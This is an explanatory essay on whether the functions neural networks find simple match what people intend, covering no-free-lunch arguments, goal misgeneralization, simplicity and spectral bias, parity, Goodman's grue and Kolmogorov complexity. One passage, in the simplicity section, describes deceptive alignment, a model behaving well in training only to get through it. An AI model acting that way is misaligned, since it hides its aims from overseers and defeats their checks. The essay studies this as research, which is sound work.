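# Whether what neural networks find simple matches what people intend

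## Many rules fit the same examples

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. However many examples people supply, there are always several rules that fit all of them but give different answers for some new input. Something besides the data has to determine which of those rules the network learns, and researchers call this its inductive bias. In practice, networks often learn rules that are simple in some sense. This matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, because the rule that seems simple and obvious to people may not be the one that is simple for the network.

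### What a network learns

A network is a mathematical function that returns an output for every possible input. An image classifier takes in the numbers that give the colour of each pixel and returns a label such as "cat". A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each word that might come next. The network computes its output through a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, and each setting of the weights gives one function.

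Training is a search for weights that give the right answers on the training examples. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, starts from random weights. It compares the network's outputs on a handful of examples with the correct answers, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The error depends only on the network's outputs on the training examples.

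Suppose someone trains a network to sort pictures into two classes. Every picture in class A shows a red square, and every picture in class B shows a blue circle. A rule that sorts by colour and a rule that sorts by shape would both classify every training picture correctly. But the colour rule would put a red circle in A, and the shape rule would put it in B. The training pictures give no reason to favour either answer, because every red shape was a square and every blue shape was a circle, and adding ten thousand more of the same pictures would not change that.

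### Counting the rules that fit

Colour and shape are not even the only candidates. Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of picture, and a rule has to put each kind in A or B, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training set fixes the answer for red squares and blue circles and leaves the other two kinds free. Four rules survive:

| Rule | Red square | Blue circle | Red circle | Blue square |
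|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by colour | A | B | A | B |
| Sort by shape | A | B | B | A |
| A if red or square | A | B | A | A |
| A only if red and square | A | B | B | B |

Two of the four put the red circle in A and two put it in B. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the same kind of tie occurs whenever all possible functions are counted. If there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the answers for m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit those answers. For any unseen input and any label, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give the input that label. A learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely would therefore still be guessing on every unseen input, however much it trained. Results of this kind are called No Free Lunch theorems.

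Experience with earlier problems cannot by itself show which rules tend to work. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to a series of whole learning problems and find that the next problem is just as undetermined as the next input was. They illustrate this with a population of creatures, each with one function wired in, where a wrong answer means death. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days of selection do no better than chance on day four. They do better only if some functions were more common than others in the starting population.

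With real inputs, a learner sees only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The number of possible colour images of that size has about 7,400 digits.

Any network that does better than chance on unseen inputs has an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the training data equally well. Part of this bias comes from the network's architecture, the fixed plan of how its calculations connect. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a plain network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always in the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network sorted by location, and it did no better than guessing once the stars and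 moons were moved elsewhere. According to the paper, a convolutional network could not have sorted by location, because its design applies the same small filters all over the picture. The training procedure also contributes to the bias, because gradient descent reaches some functions more readily than others, even when the architecture can express them all.

Which rule a network learns also depends partly on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records while changing only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. The copies did equally well on ordinary tests, but their results differed, sometimes widely, on tests with specially designed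 inputs. An inductive bias can thus favour a group of functions without singling out one of them.

### Fresh examples and new kinds of input

Developers normally test a network by setting aside a random portion of the data before training and scoring the finished network on it. This catches a network that has only memorised its training examples. It cannot show whether the network learned the colour rule or the shape rule, because the portion set aside also consists of red squares and blue circles, so both rules score 100%.

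The limitation is built into the theory behind the test. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that statistical learning theory assumes training examples and new examples are drawn independently from one fixed source with one fixed mix of cases. A classifier's "true risk" is the chance that it mislabels one more draw from that source. If the source never produces red circles, the true risk of both rules is zero. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) makes the point generally. Functions that are all nearly perfect on a source give nearly identical answers on it, so no sample from it can be used to tell them apart. *Position* (Reizinger et al.) describes language models that behave very differently despite having practically the same test loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text.

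A distribution shift is a difference between the kind of inputs seen in training and the kind seen later. The red circle is about the smallest possible case. Lee and colleagues take a more serious one from earlier work on chest X-rays. Many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones in need of a diagnosis. For language models, the shift may be in the situation or in the software around the model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between the hope that a model's good behaviour in training will carry over to real-world situations and the hope that it will continue inside a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets the model act. The paper argues that researchers have neglected the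 scaffold.

The correct answer for the red circle depends on what somebody wanted. A person sorting paint samples wants it in A with the other red things, while a person sorting wooden blocks by the hole they fit through wants it in B, and both could have provided exactly the same training set. Intended generalization is the behaviour on unseen inputs that the people who chose the training data wanted, which the data may or may not reflect.

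Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, uses a similar example, with made-up objects called "thneebs" that share both a colour and a shape. Most readers, asked to pick out another thneeb, go by shape, whereas a network would probably go by colour. Cotra comments that the network starts from different assumptions than the reader but has made no logical mistake, and there is no proof that the reader's assumptions are right.

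The same thing happens with systems that act, where more is at stake. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed between episodes. During training, a partner bot always visited the spheres correctly, so "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow the partner" produced the same behaviour. The researchers then swapped in a partner that took a wrong order. They wanted the agent to detect the penalties, which were part of its input, and start exploring for itself. Instead, it kept following the partner and accumulated so much negative reward that it scored worse than an agent that stood still would have.

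The training reward was correct, and the agent's skill at getting around obstacles carried over. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization only for this combination of intact skill and wrong aim. When they flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck, which is also a failure but a much less harmful one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an experiment with the same structure. An agent learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level, and when the coin was elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end.

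Adding the missing examples works when people know what is missing. Another of Shah and colleagues' agents had to gather apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept collecting shields long after the last monster was gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters and switched to apples as intended. Lee and colleagues have one network learn several rules that all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. A person then labels a few of the disputed inputs to select a rule. In tests where two cues matched perfectly in training, four such labels worked better than 128 labels used with two ordinary retraining methods.

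But somebody has to know roughly what the new setting looks like. Even in the toy example, one extra label is not quite enough. Putting a red circle in class A eliminates the shape rule but leaves two others, "sort by colour" and "A if red or square", which disagree about the blue square. With ten two-way features instead of two, there are 1,024 combinations to cover, and nobody can list all the features of a photograph or a conversation. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, suggest writing down many separate requirements, each with its own data and pass mark, then training on some and testing on others. They show how to measure whether success carries over, but leave open when it will and how to choose requirements that capture what people meant.

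### Simplicity as the tie-breaker

When several rules fit the data, the traditional advice is to take the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Asked where it takes 0, nearly everyone will say 0, but the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits the three examples just as well and gives −352. Simplicity might also explain why large networks usually work on new data, when they could instead memorise their training sets and fail on anything new. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, attribute this success to structure in the data together with an inductive bias towards simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems favour a small set of candidate functions, and that no theorem links the simplicity of a single function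 to accuracy on new data. In their view, the word "simplicity" hides an assumption about the world that still needs an argument. The objection seems right, but the dispute is only about accuracy on more data of the same kind, where sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well.

Alignment researchers care because they cannot check a capable system's behaviour in every situation it will meet. They would like to reward honest answers to questions that people can verify and get honest answers to the rest. If the intended function is also the simple one, a preference for simplicity helps a great deal. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, fear that it is not, because human values involve many edge cases and distinctions, and a cruder rule that matches them on most training inputs may well be simpler. The talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*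 applies the colour-and-shape example to the worst case, a model that behaves well in training only to get through it. Its behaviour there would match that of a model with the intended aims. Which model training produces would again depend on inductive bias, and researchers disagree about which one that bias favours.

The hope that simplicity will favour what people intend runs together three questions that need separate answers.

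A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by a stated measure. If the measure is the number of words needed to state a rule, a learner with this bias would tend to pass over "red or square" and "red and square" in the table in favour of "red" or "square" alone. Whether real networks have such a bias, and how strong it is, must be tested by experiment.

Whether the preferred functions are simple depends on how simplicity is measured. Counting words narrows the choice to colour or shape but leaves those two tied, because each takes one word. Other measures can break the tie, though not necessarily in favour of the same one. A program can read the colour of a plain red figure from a single pixel inside it, while its shape depends on the relative positions of many pixels. To most people, however, shape is the more natural way to say what a thing is.

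Whether a network's inductive bias helps depends on whether the function people intended is simple by the measure that governs the network. With the same strong bias towards colour, a network will learn the rule intended by the person with the paint samples but not the one intended by the person with the wooden blocks.

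## What it means for a network to prefer simple functions

The claim that networks prefer simple functions can mean at least five things, depending on the measure of simplicity. A function may count as simple because a short program computes it, because a large share of a network's weight settings produce it, because its output changes little or slowly as the input changes, because a network can compute it with small weights, or because networks learn it early in training. A function that is simple by one measure is often simple by the others, but not always. The standard exception is parity, which a very short program can compute but which is hard for networks to learn.

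### Short programs and large volumes

The description length of a function is the number of bits it takes to write the function down in a given language. In a programming language, the length of the shortest program that computes a function f is called the Kolmogorov complexity of f, or K(f). K(f) depends somewhat on the language, and no algorithm can calculate it for every function. Experimenters therefore use compression as a substitute. They write the function's outputs as a string of zeros and ones and apply a method such as Lempel–Ziv, which builds a dictionary of the patterns in the string. A repetitive string needs only a small dictionary, so it gets a low complexity score.

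The parameter volume of a function f is the share of a network's possible weight settings that produce it. Experimenters estimate it by drawing weights at random many times, without training the network, and counting how often each function appears. These counts give an estimate of P(f), the probability that randomly drawn weights make the network compute f. Unlike K(f), P(f) depends on the network and on how the weights are drawn.

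Theory gives a reason to expect the two measures to be related. If a computer runs random strings of bits as programs, any particular program of l bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so a result whose shortest program has K bits must appear with a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ. The coding theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, shows that it cannot appear much more often. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version of the theorem for systems that are not general-purpose computers, and found the predicted pattern in models of RNA folding, plant growth and financial trading. Their version requires several conditions, mainly that the system's own rules are short compared with its outputs and that it has far more possible inputs than outputs. A neural network seems to meet these conditions if the weights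 count as the input and the resulting function as the output.

### A hundred million random networks

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) tested the prediction on a network small enough to study in detail. It had seven inputs, two layers of 40 units and one output, and each input and output was either 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible lists, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

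To check that the network could express practically all of these functions, the researchers trained it on each of 1,000 picked at random, and it fitted every one perfectly. Then, without any training, they drew random weights 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They scored each function's list of 128 answers with a Lempel–Ziv measure.

If all functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again, and the frequent ones had low complexity. The pattern was the same with other measures of complexity, including the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. The results fit under a ceiling of the form

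P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

Here f is one particular function, and P(f) is the probability that random weights produce it. K̃(f) is a compression score that approximates the function's true Kolmogorov complexity. The constants a and b depend on the network and the compression method but not on f. The upper bound on P(f) falls faster with complexity when a is larger, and b shifts the whole bound up or down. Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted values of about 0.38 for a and 0 for b. With those values, the bound halves with each additional 2.6 units of complexity. It is about 1 in 200 for a function with a score of 20 and about 4 in a trillion for one with a score of 100.

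Because the bound is only an upper limit on probability, it requires likely functions to be simple but allows simple functions to be very unlikely. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* describes many simple but rare outputs as a typical feature of these systems.

The researchers also trained the network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. They compared the network with an unbiased learner, which picks uniformly at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training answers. When the target function was simple, the network found much simpler functions than the unbiased learner and made fewer mistakes on the unseen inputs. This advantage shrank as the target became more complex and disappeared for targets of nearly maximal complexity.

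### Why the bound is not enough

The bound limits the probability of each complex function, but complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a random network may still be more likely to compute a complex one. As Dingle and colleagues themselves point out, the bound therefore does not imply that a random network will probably compute something simple.

Suppose there are 2ᴷ functions of complexity K, which is roughly how the count grows. There are then about a thousand functions of complexity 10 and about 10³⁰ of complexity 100. If each additional bit of complexity halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel, and a random draw is equally likely to land in either group. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, by a factor of 2^0.9 per bit, any single function of complexity 10 is still about 2 × 10²⁴ times as likely as any single function of complexity 100, but the complex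 group as a whole is 512 times as likely as the simple one.

(The fitted value of 0.38 does not mean that Valle Pérez and colleagues' network was on the wrong side of this line. Lempel–Ziv scores are not true bits, and part of what the constant a does is to convert between the two.)

Something very close to the made-up example happens in real networks. In follow-up work to the earlier experiment, on an "inbuilt Occam's razor", Mingard and colleagues used the same seven inputs with a ten-layer network and drew its weights from bell curves of different widths. At a width of 1, every level of complexity had nearly the same total probability, so the preference for simple functions almost exactly offset their scarcity. At a width of 8, random draws gave mostly complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

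A flat distribution is enough to favor a simple target once there are training data. Suppose the target has a complexity of 20 bits, so that it holds about one part in 2²⁰ of the probability at its level. An unrelated function will fit 40 yes-or-no examples by luck about once in 2⁴⁰. After 40 examples, the target therefore outweighs the functions that fit by luck at any one level by about a million to one. For a learner without any bias, the target starts with one chance in 2¹²⁸, and the functions that fit by luck far outweigh it.

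This is an application of Bayes' rule. Before training, each function has its probability P(f). The training data rule out every function that gets an example wrong, and the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities. Real training uses gradient descent rather than drawing random weights until some fit, so it was an open question whether it would give similar results. Mingard and colleagues trained their networks from 1,000 random starting points and compared the complexity of the resulting functions with a prediction based on random weights alone. The prediction matched the main trends for simple and complex targets and for small and large training sets. On simple targets, the network with the narrow bell curve made far fewer errors than the one with the wide curve, which tended to find functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

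The evidence from realistic data is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained plain networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Wider bell curves and more layers, which weaken the bias towards simplicity, led to more errors on new images from both datasets. But these systems are too large for the full calculation, so the argument relies on their resemblance to the small one. The researchers also expect gradient descent to add other biases, which they think may matter a good deal in large language models.

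### How much comes from the architecture

Mingard and colleagues could strengthen or weaken the bias only because their networks used tanh as the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. With the more common ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, changing the width of the bell curve hardly affected the bias.

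In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) systematically studied such choices. They gave random weights to networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid of points and displayed the outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured each picture's complexity in three ways. The first was compressibility, as before. The second was frequency. Any such picture can be written as a sum of waves, and it counts as simple if low-frequency waves contribute most of it. The third was similar but used polynomials of increasing order instead of waves. The three scores agreed closely.

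Nearly all the ReLU networks produced smooth, simple pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. Networks with tanh or sine activations produced more complex pictures as depth or weight size grew. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, pushed every network towards simple functions. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard range, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, pushed networks towards more complex functions. The number of units per layer had no effect.

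The bias is therefore not inherent to neural networks. To show this, Teney and colleagues built a network out of fixed sine waves in which all frequencies were equally likely. Its random pictures looked like television static. Gradient descent could train it like any other network, but it was practically useless on new data.

The choice of architecture still mattered after training. In one task, the inputs were lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more rapidly the label switches as the sum increases. The ReLU network could fit the training data in all three versions, but it gave good answers on new inputs only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers had tuned the scale of their internal signals. (The same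 adjustment can change which of two cues a network relies on.)

This differs from the view of Mingard and colleagues mostly in emphasis. The designs that people actually use do have a built-in preference for simple functions, and Teney and colleagues suspect that those designs became popular because this bias suits real-world data. They found a similar bias in an untrained version of the language model GPT-2, whose random weights generated relatively repetitive text, and changing its components shifted the bias in much the same way. Most of their networks were very small, though, and they stress that gradient descent can reach complex functions even in networks where random weights almost never produce them.

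### Slow waves first

A function, or part of one, can be called simple if it appears early in training. The best-known finding about the order in which networks learn is also based on frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a curve made by adding ten sine waves, the slowest with 5 cycles over the interval and the fastest with 50. The network learned the slow waves first and the fast ones last, even when the fast waves were up to ten times as tall and fitting them would have reduced the error most. This tendency is known as spectral bias.

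This preference also appears with more realistic data. Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of handwritten digit apart, but added a wave-like disturbance to the correct answers. A slow disturbance made the network do worse on clean data. With a fast one, the network learned the true distinction first and did well on clean data for a while, then got worse as it began to fit the disturbance. Stopping training at the right moment would have given nearly the same result as training without the disturbance.

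Rahaman and colleagues connected the order of learning to parameter volume. They took networks that had learned a sum of waves and changed all the weights slightly in random directions. The networks still reproduced the slow waves but lost the fast ones. Fast waves seem to require precise coordination among many weights, which few weight settings provide. The results of Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest a similar connection for description length, since their network needed more training steps to fit more complex targets.

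For ordinary networks and ordinary targets, functions that compress well also tend to be smooth, occupy a large volume of parameter space and be quick to learn. One reason may be the size of the weights. A function that oscillates rapidly has to be steep, and the steepness of a ReLU network is limited by the product of the sizes of its layers' weights. Training starts with small weights and increases them gradually, which is why, according to Rahaman and colleagues, networks learn rapid oscillations later.

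### Small weights

The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights, usually using the sum of their squares. By this measure, a function is simple if some network with a small norm computes it. The measure matters in practice because developers routinely train with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little after each update and generally improves performance on new data.

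Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that for one class of networks, this measure and description length are very nearly the same. The theorem reads

min ‖θ‖ᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

On the left, θ stands for all the weights of a network that computes f, and ‖θ‖ᵖ is the sum of their absolute values, each raised to the power p (with p = 2, the sum of squares). The weights can only take values in steps of a fixed size δ. If every weight is either zero or as small as the steps allow, the left side equals the number of non-zero weights. The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. As a rough illustration, a function whose shortest program has a million bits would need about 50,000 non-zero weights.

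The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. Given a network, one can write a program that lists its non-zero weights and then simulates it. Most of the program's length is spent recording where each weight is, which takes about log₂ N bits for each of N weights, hence the logarithm in the formula. Given a program, one can build a network that stores the program's bits in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights and then runs it. Musat shows that both constructions waste at most a negligible amount of space.

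The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The network must apply the same layers repeatedly and have unlimited memory, so that it can compute anything a computer can, whereas most networks apply a fixed number of layers once. The equivalence holds only in the limit of very complex functions. Most importantly, the theorem applies to the network with the smallest possible norm, and Musat does not discuss whether training would find that network. A developer would also have to choose the right weight decay strength for the task.

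The theorem also does not carry over to parameter volume. Musat looked at increasingly large networks of this kind with independently drawn random weights, and found that either almost none had a small norm or almost none ever produced output. This differs from what Mingard and colleagues found for ordinary networks, and it means that a preference for small weights and a preference for large volumes are not automatically the same.

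### Parity

The parity function returns 1 if the number of ones in its input is even and 0 if it is odd. By description length, it is one of the simplest functions, because a program of a line or two can compute it by going through the input and switching the answer at every 1. For seven inputs, the full list of 128 answers is almost as easy to write down. The list starts as a single 1, and each step appends a copy with every digit flipped, which gives 10, then 1001, then 10010110, and the complete list after seven steps.

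For inputs made of zeros and ones, the natural counterpart to frequency is sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of digits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs. Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, because flipping any digit always changes the answer. It can be compared with two other functions that have short programs, one that returns the first digit and another, majority, that returns 1 if there are more ones than zeros.

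| Function of seven inputs | Average sensitivity | Inputs at which no single flip changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 0 of 128 |
| Majority | about 2.2 | 58 of 128 |
| Parity | 7 | 0 of 128 |

Sensitivity better predicts what networks find simple here. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) reports an experiment with a version of parity that depends on only a hidden subset of the inputs. The network was provably large enough to represent the correct function. But training became harder as the number of inputs grew, and at around 30 inputs the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

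The examples contained enough information to identify the correct subset. It takes only 30 bits to specify which of 30 inputs count, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a standard method for solving systems of equations finds the subset quickly if the examples contain no errors. The difficulty comes from learning by small improvements. A rule with the wrong subset agrees with the right rule on exactly half of all inputs, even if it is wrong about only one position, so a nearly correct subset is no more accurate than any other wrong one. As *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) explains, gradient descent therefore adjusts the weights in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct.

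For transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, parameter volume leads to the same conclusion as sensitivity. A transformer can compute parity with certain weight settings, but Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that these settings are isolated when inputs are long, since even a tiny change to the weights usually produces a much less sensitive function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, showed that a transformer with random weights will, with probability 1, fail to compute parity once the inputs are long enough. It fails because almost every transformer has some long inputs at which no single flip changes its answer, while any single flip changes the parity of an input.

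Kövér and colleagues found that a random transformer practically always has at least one such input, while a function picked completely at random has one about 63% of the time. The bias is therefore real and doesn't only reflect how common such inputs are among functions in general. The transformers they trained on parity failed too, while those trained on majority succeeded.

Their theorem also applies to the function that returns the first digit, which has no such inputs either. Yet transformers reliably learn that function at moderate lengths. A result about volume in the limit of very long inputs is therefore a poor guide to what a network will learn from inputs of ordinary length, even when the function is very simple.

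The difficulty of parity also depends on the network. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, learn parity easily and then handle inputs longer than those in training. Parity is easy for them because they only have to store one bit and flip it at every 1. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports that random weights in a common recurrent design produced five-digit parity over 60,000 times as often as picking functions at random would. Parity is harder for other networks but still possible, since *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* proves that gradient descent can learn it efficiently from carefully chosen starting weights. The program for parity is equally short in all these cases, but how easily a network can reach it depends on the network and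 the training method.

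## Simple by whose measure?

Description length, the number of bits it takes to write a rule down, is an unreliable guide to what a network finds simple, as parity shows. It also depends on the language used, so a rule that is short in one language can be long in another.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date, say 2036, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the second rule implies that emeralds first observed in 2036 or later will be blue.

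Goodman argued that "green" is simpler than "grue" only for people who start with "green" and "blue", because they need a date and an "or" to define "grue". The word "bleen" is the opposite of "grue" and covers blue things first observed before 2036 and green things not observed before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2036, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would look contrived to them.

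According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that people can project onto new cases from those they cannot. Goodman thought the difference was entrenchment, meaning that people have made many successful predictions with "green" but not with "grue". *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this does not solve the puzzle. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that natural selection shaped people's sense of which things are alike. Either proposal might explain why people mostly agree about what is simple. A network has neither people's record of predictions nor their evolutionary history, except for whatever its training data pass on.

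The same trick works on the red squares and blue circles. Call a picture "matched" if it shows a red square or a blue circle, as every training picture does, and "mixed" if it shows a red circle or a blue square. A language with words for colour and matching but none for shape can still express shape, since a square is something "red and matched, or blue and mixed". The table shows how many descriptive words each of the four surviving rules needs in three such languages.

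| Rule | Words for colour and shape | Words for colour and matching | Words for shape and matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by colour | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sort by shape | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A if red or square | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A only if red and square | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In the second language, the shape rule is longer than the two rules that seem contrived in English. A network's architecture and training make some features easier to compute than others, and those features have much the same effect as the words in the table.

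### The invariance theorem

Programming languages seem to offer a way out, because any general-purpose language can imitate any other. The invariance theorem makes this precise. For any two universal languages U and V, meaning languages in which one can write every possible program, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x in the programming language U, and K_V(x) is the same for V. Putting an interpreter for V, written in U, in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program that also produces x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and neither interpreter depends on x, so K_U(x) and K_V(x) differ by at most a constant that is the same for every x.

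Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that whether Kolmogorov complexity is objective depends on the order of the choices. If someone fixes two languages and then considers longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks towards zero. But if the string comes first, a suitable choice of languages can make the difference as large as one likes. For example, given any universal language and any rule, however long, one can build a new language in which the program "0" stands for that rule and "1" followed by an old program does what the old program did. The new language is still universal, but the rule now takes only one bit to write.

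Suppose the constant for two languages is 10,000 bits, the length of an interpreter slightly larger than a kilobyte. The theorem then allows the colour rule to be 5,000 bits shorter than the shape rule in one language and 5,000 bits longer in the other. A learner that gives each rule a starting probability of 2⁻ᴷ would favour colour by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ in the first language and shape by the same factor in the second. Training on more red squares and blue circles would not change this ratio, because both rules classify them correctly.

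Examples on which the rules disagree eventually correct a bad choice of language, but this may take a long time. Solomonoff induction is an idealised learning method that combines the predictions of all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Sterkenburg measures its errors in bits, with a fifty-fifty guess at a yes-or-no question counting as one bit. Its total error exceeds that of any single predictor in the mixture by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that predictor's starting weight. If a change of language lowers the right predictor's weight by a factor of 2^10,000, this limit rises by 10,000 bits, the error from 10,000 fifty-fifty guesses. That increase is negligible over an endless series of predictions, but not for an AI system that meets a new kind of situation only a few dozen times.

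Because simplicity depends on the description language, the claim that a learner prefers simplicity can also be uninformative. Any assignment of probabilities to functions corresponds to a code in which a function with probability P has a description of about log₂(1/P) bits, so a function with probability 1/1,024 has a ten-bit description. As Sterkenburg notes, every predictor therefore has some simplicity bias. This includes one that expects emeralds to turn blue. The claim that networks prefer simple functions is informative only if researchers choose the measure of simplicity, such as Lempel–Ziv compression, without first looking at what networks prefer.

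Sterkenburg finds it interesting and possibly significant that the networks Mingard and colleagues studied favour functions that compress well, but sees little sense in treating this as a stand-in for one universal preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg thinks the useful question is which kinds of data this particular bias suits.

### Small classes and simple functions

The choice of language would be less troubling if a theorem showed that functions simple in some particular language do well on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such theorem, only of classical results about whole classes of functions.

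The classical argument is about luck. A function that is wrong about 10% of inputs has a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, of getting 200 random examples right. If the learner chooses from a class of 1,000 functions, the chance that any function this bad fits all the examples is less than one in a million. If it chooses from a trillion functions, hundreds of bad ones may fit. More generally, for a class of N functions and n examples, the following holds for every function in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

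error on new inputs ≤ error on the examples + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Because N appears only inside a logarithm, even quite large classes carry little risk of overfitting. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) imagine someone who tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and picks the best. With more than 99% probability, that model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. For infinite classes, capacity replaces ln N. It measures roughly how freely the class can fit arbitrary labels.

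This argument does not depend on what the functions look like, so a thousand very complicated functions get the same guarantee as a thousand neat ones. A class with a neat description can also have a very high capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(αx), which have only one adjustable number, α, but infinite capacity. Any number of points can be placed so that, whichever of them one chooses, some value of α makes the curve positive at exactly those points and negative at the rest.

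Large networks do not form a small class either. In one experiment, researchers replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones, and ordinary networks still fitted them almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also do well on new images. A common explanation is that networks pick simple functions from among the many that fit the data. The theorem does not support this explanation, because the theorem is about classes of functions and the explanation is about single functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this an explanatory gap.

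### Guarantees for single functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, takes the opposing view that long-established theory already explains why large networks work. Instead of treating all functions alike, one gives each function h a starting weight before seeing the data. With a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, the guarantee becomes

error on new inputs ≤ error on the examples + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

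K(h) is the length of the shortest description of h in a language fixed in advance. Any valid description gives an upper limit on K(h), so researchers compress the trained network and use the size of the resulting file as that limit.

With 50,000 examples and δ = 5%, the description must be compressed to about 1,400 bits, less than 200 bytes, to keep the penalty to ten percentage points. Refined versions of the method still give useful results. Wilson cites a calculation showing, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights would misclassify no more than 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 images.

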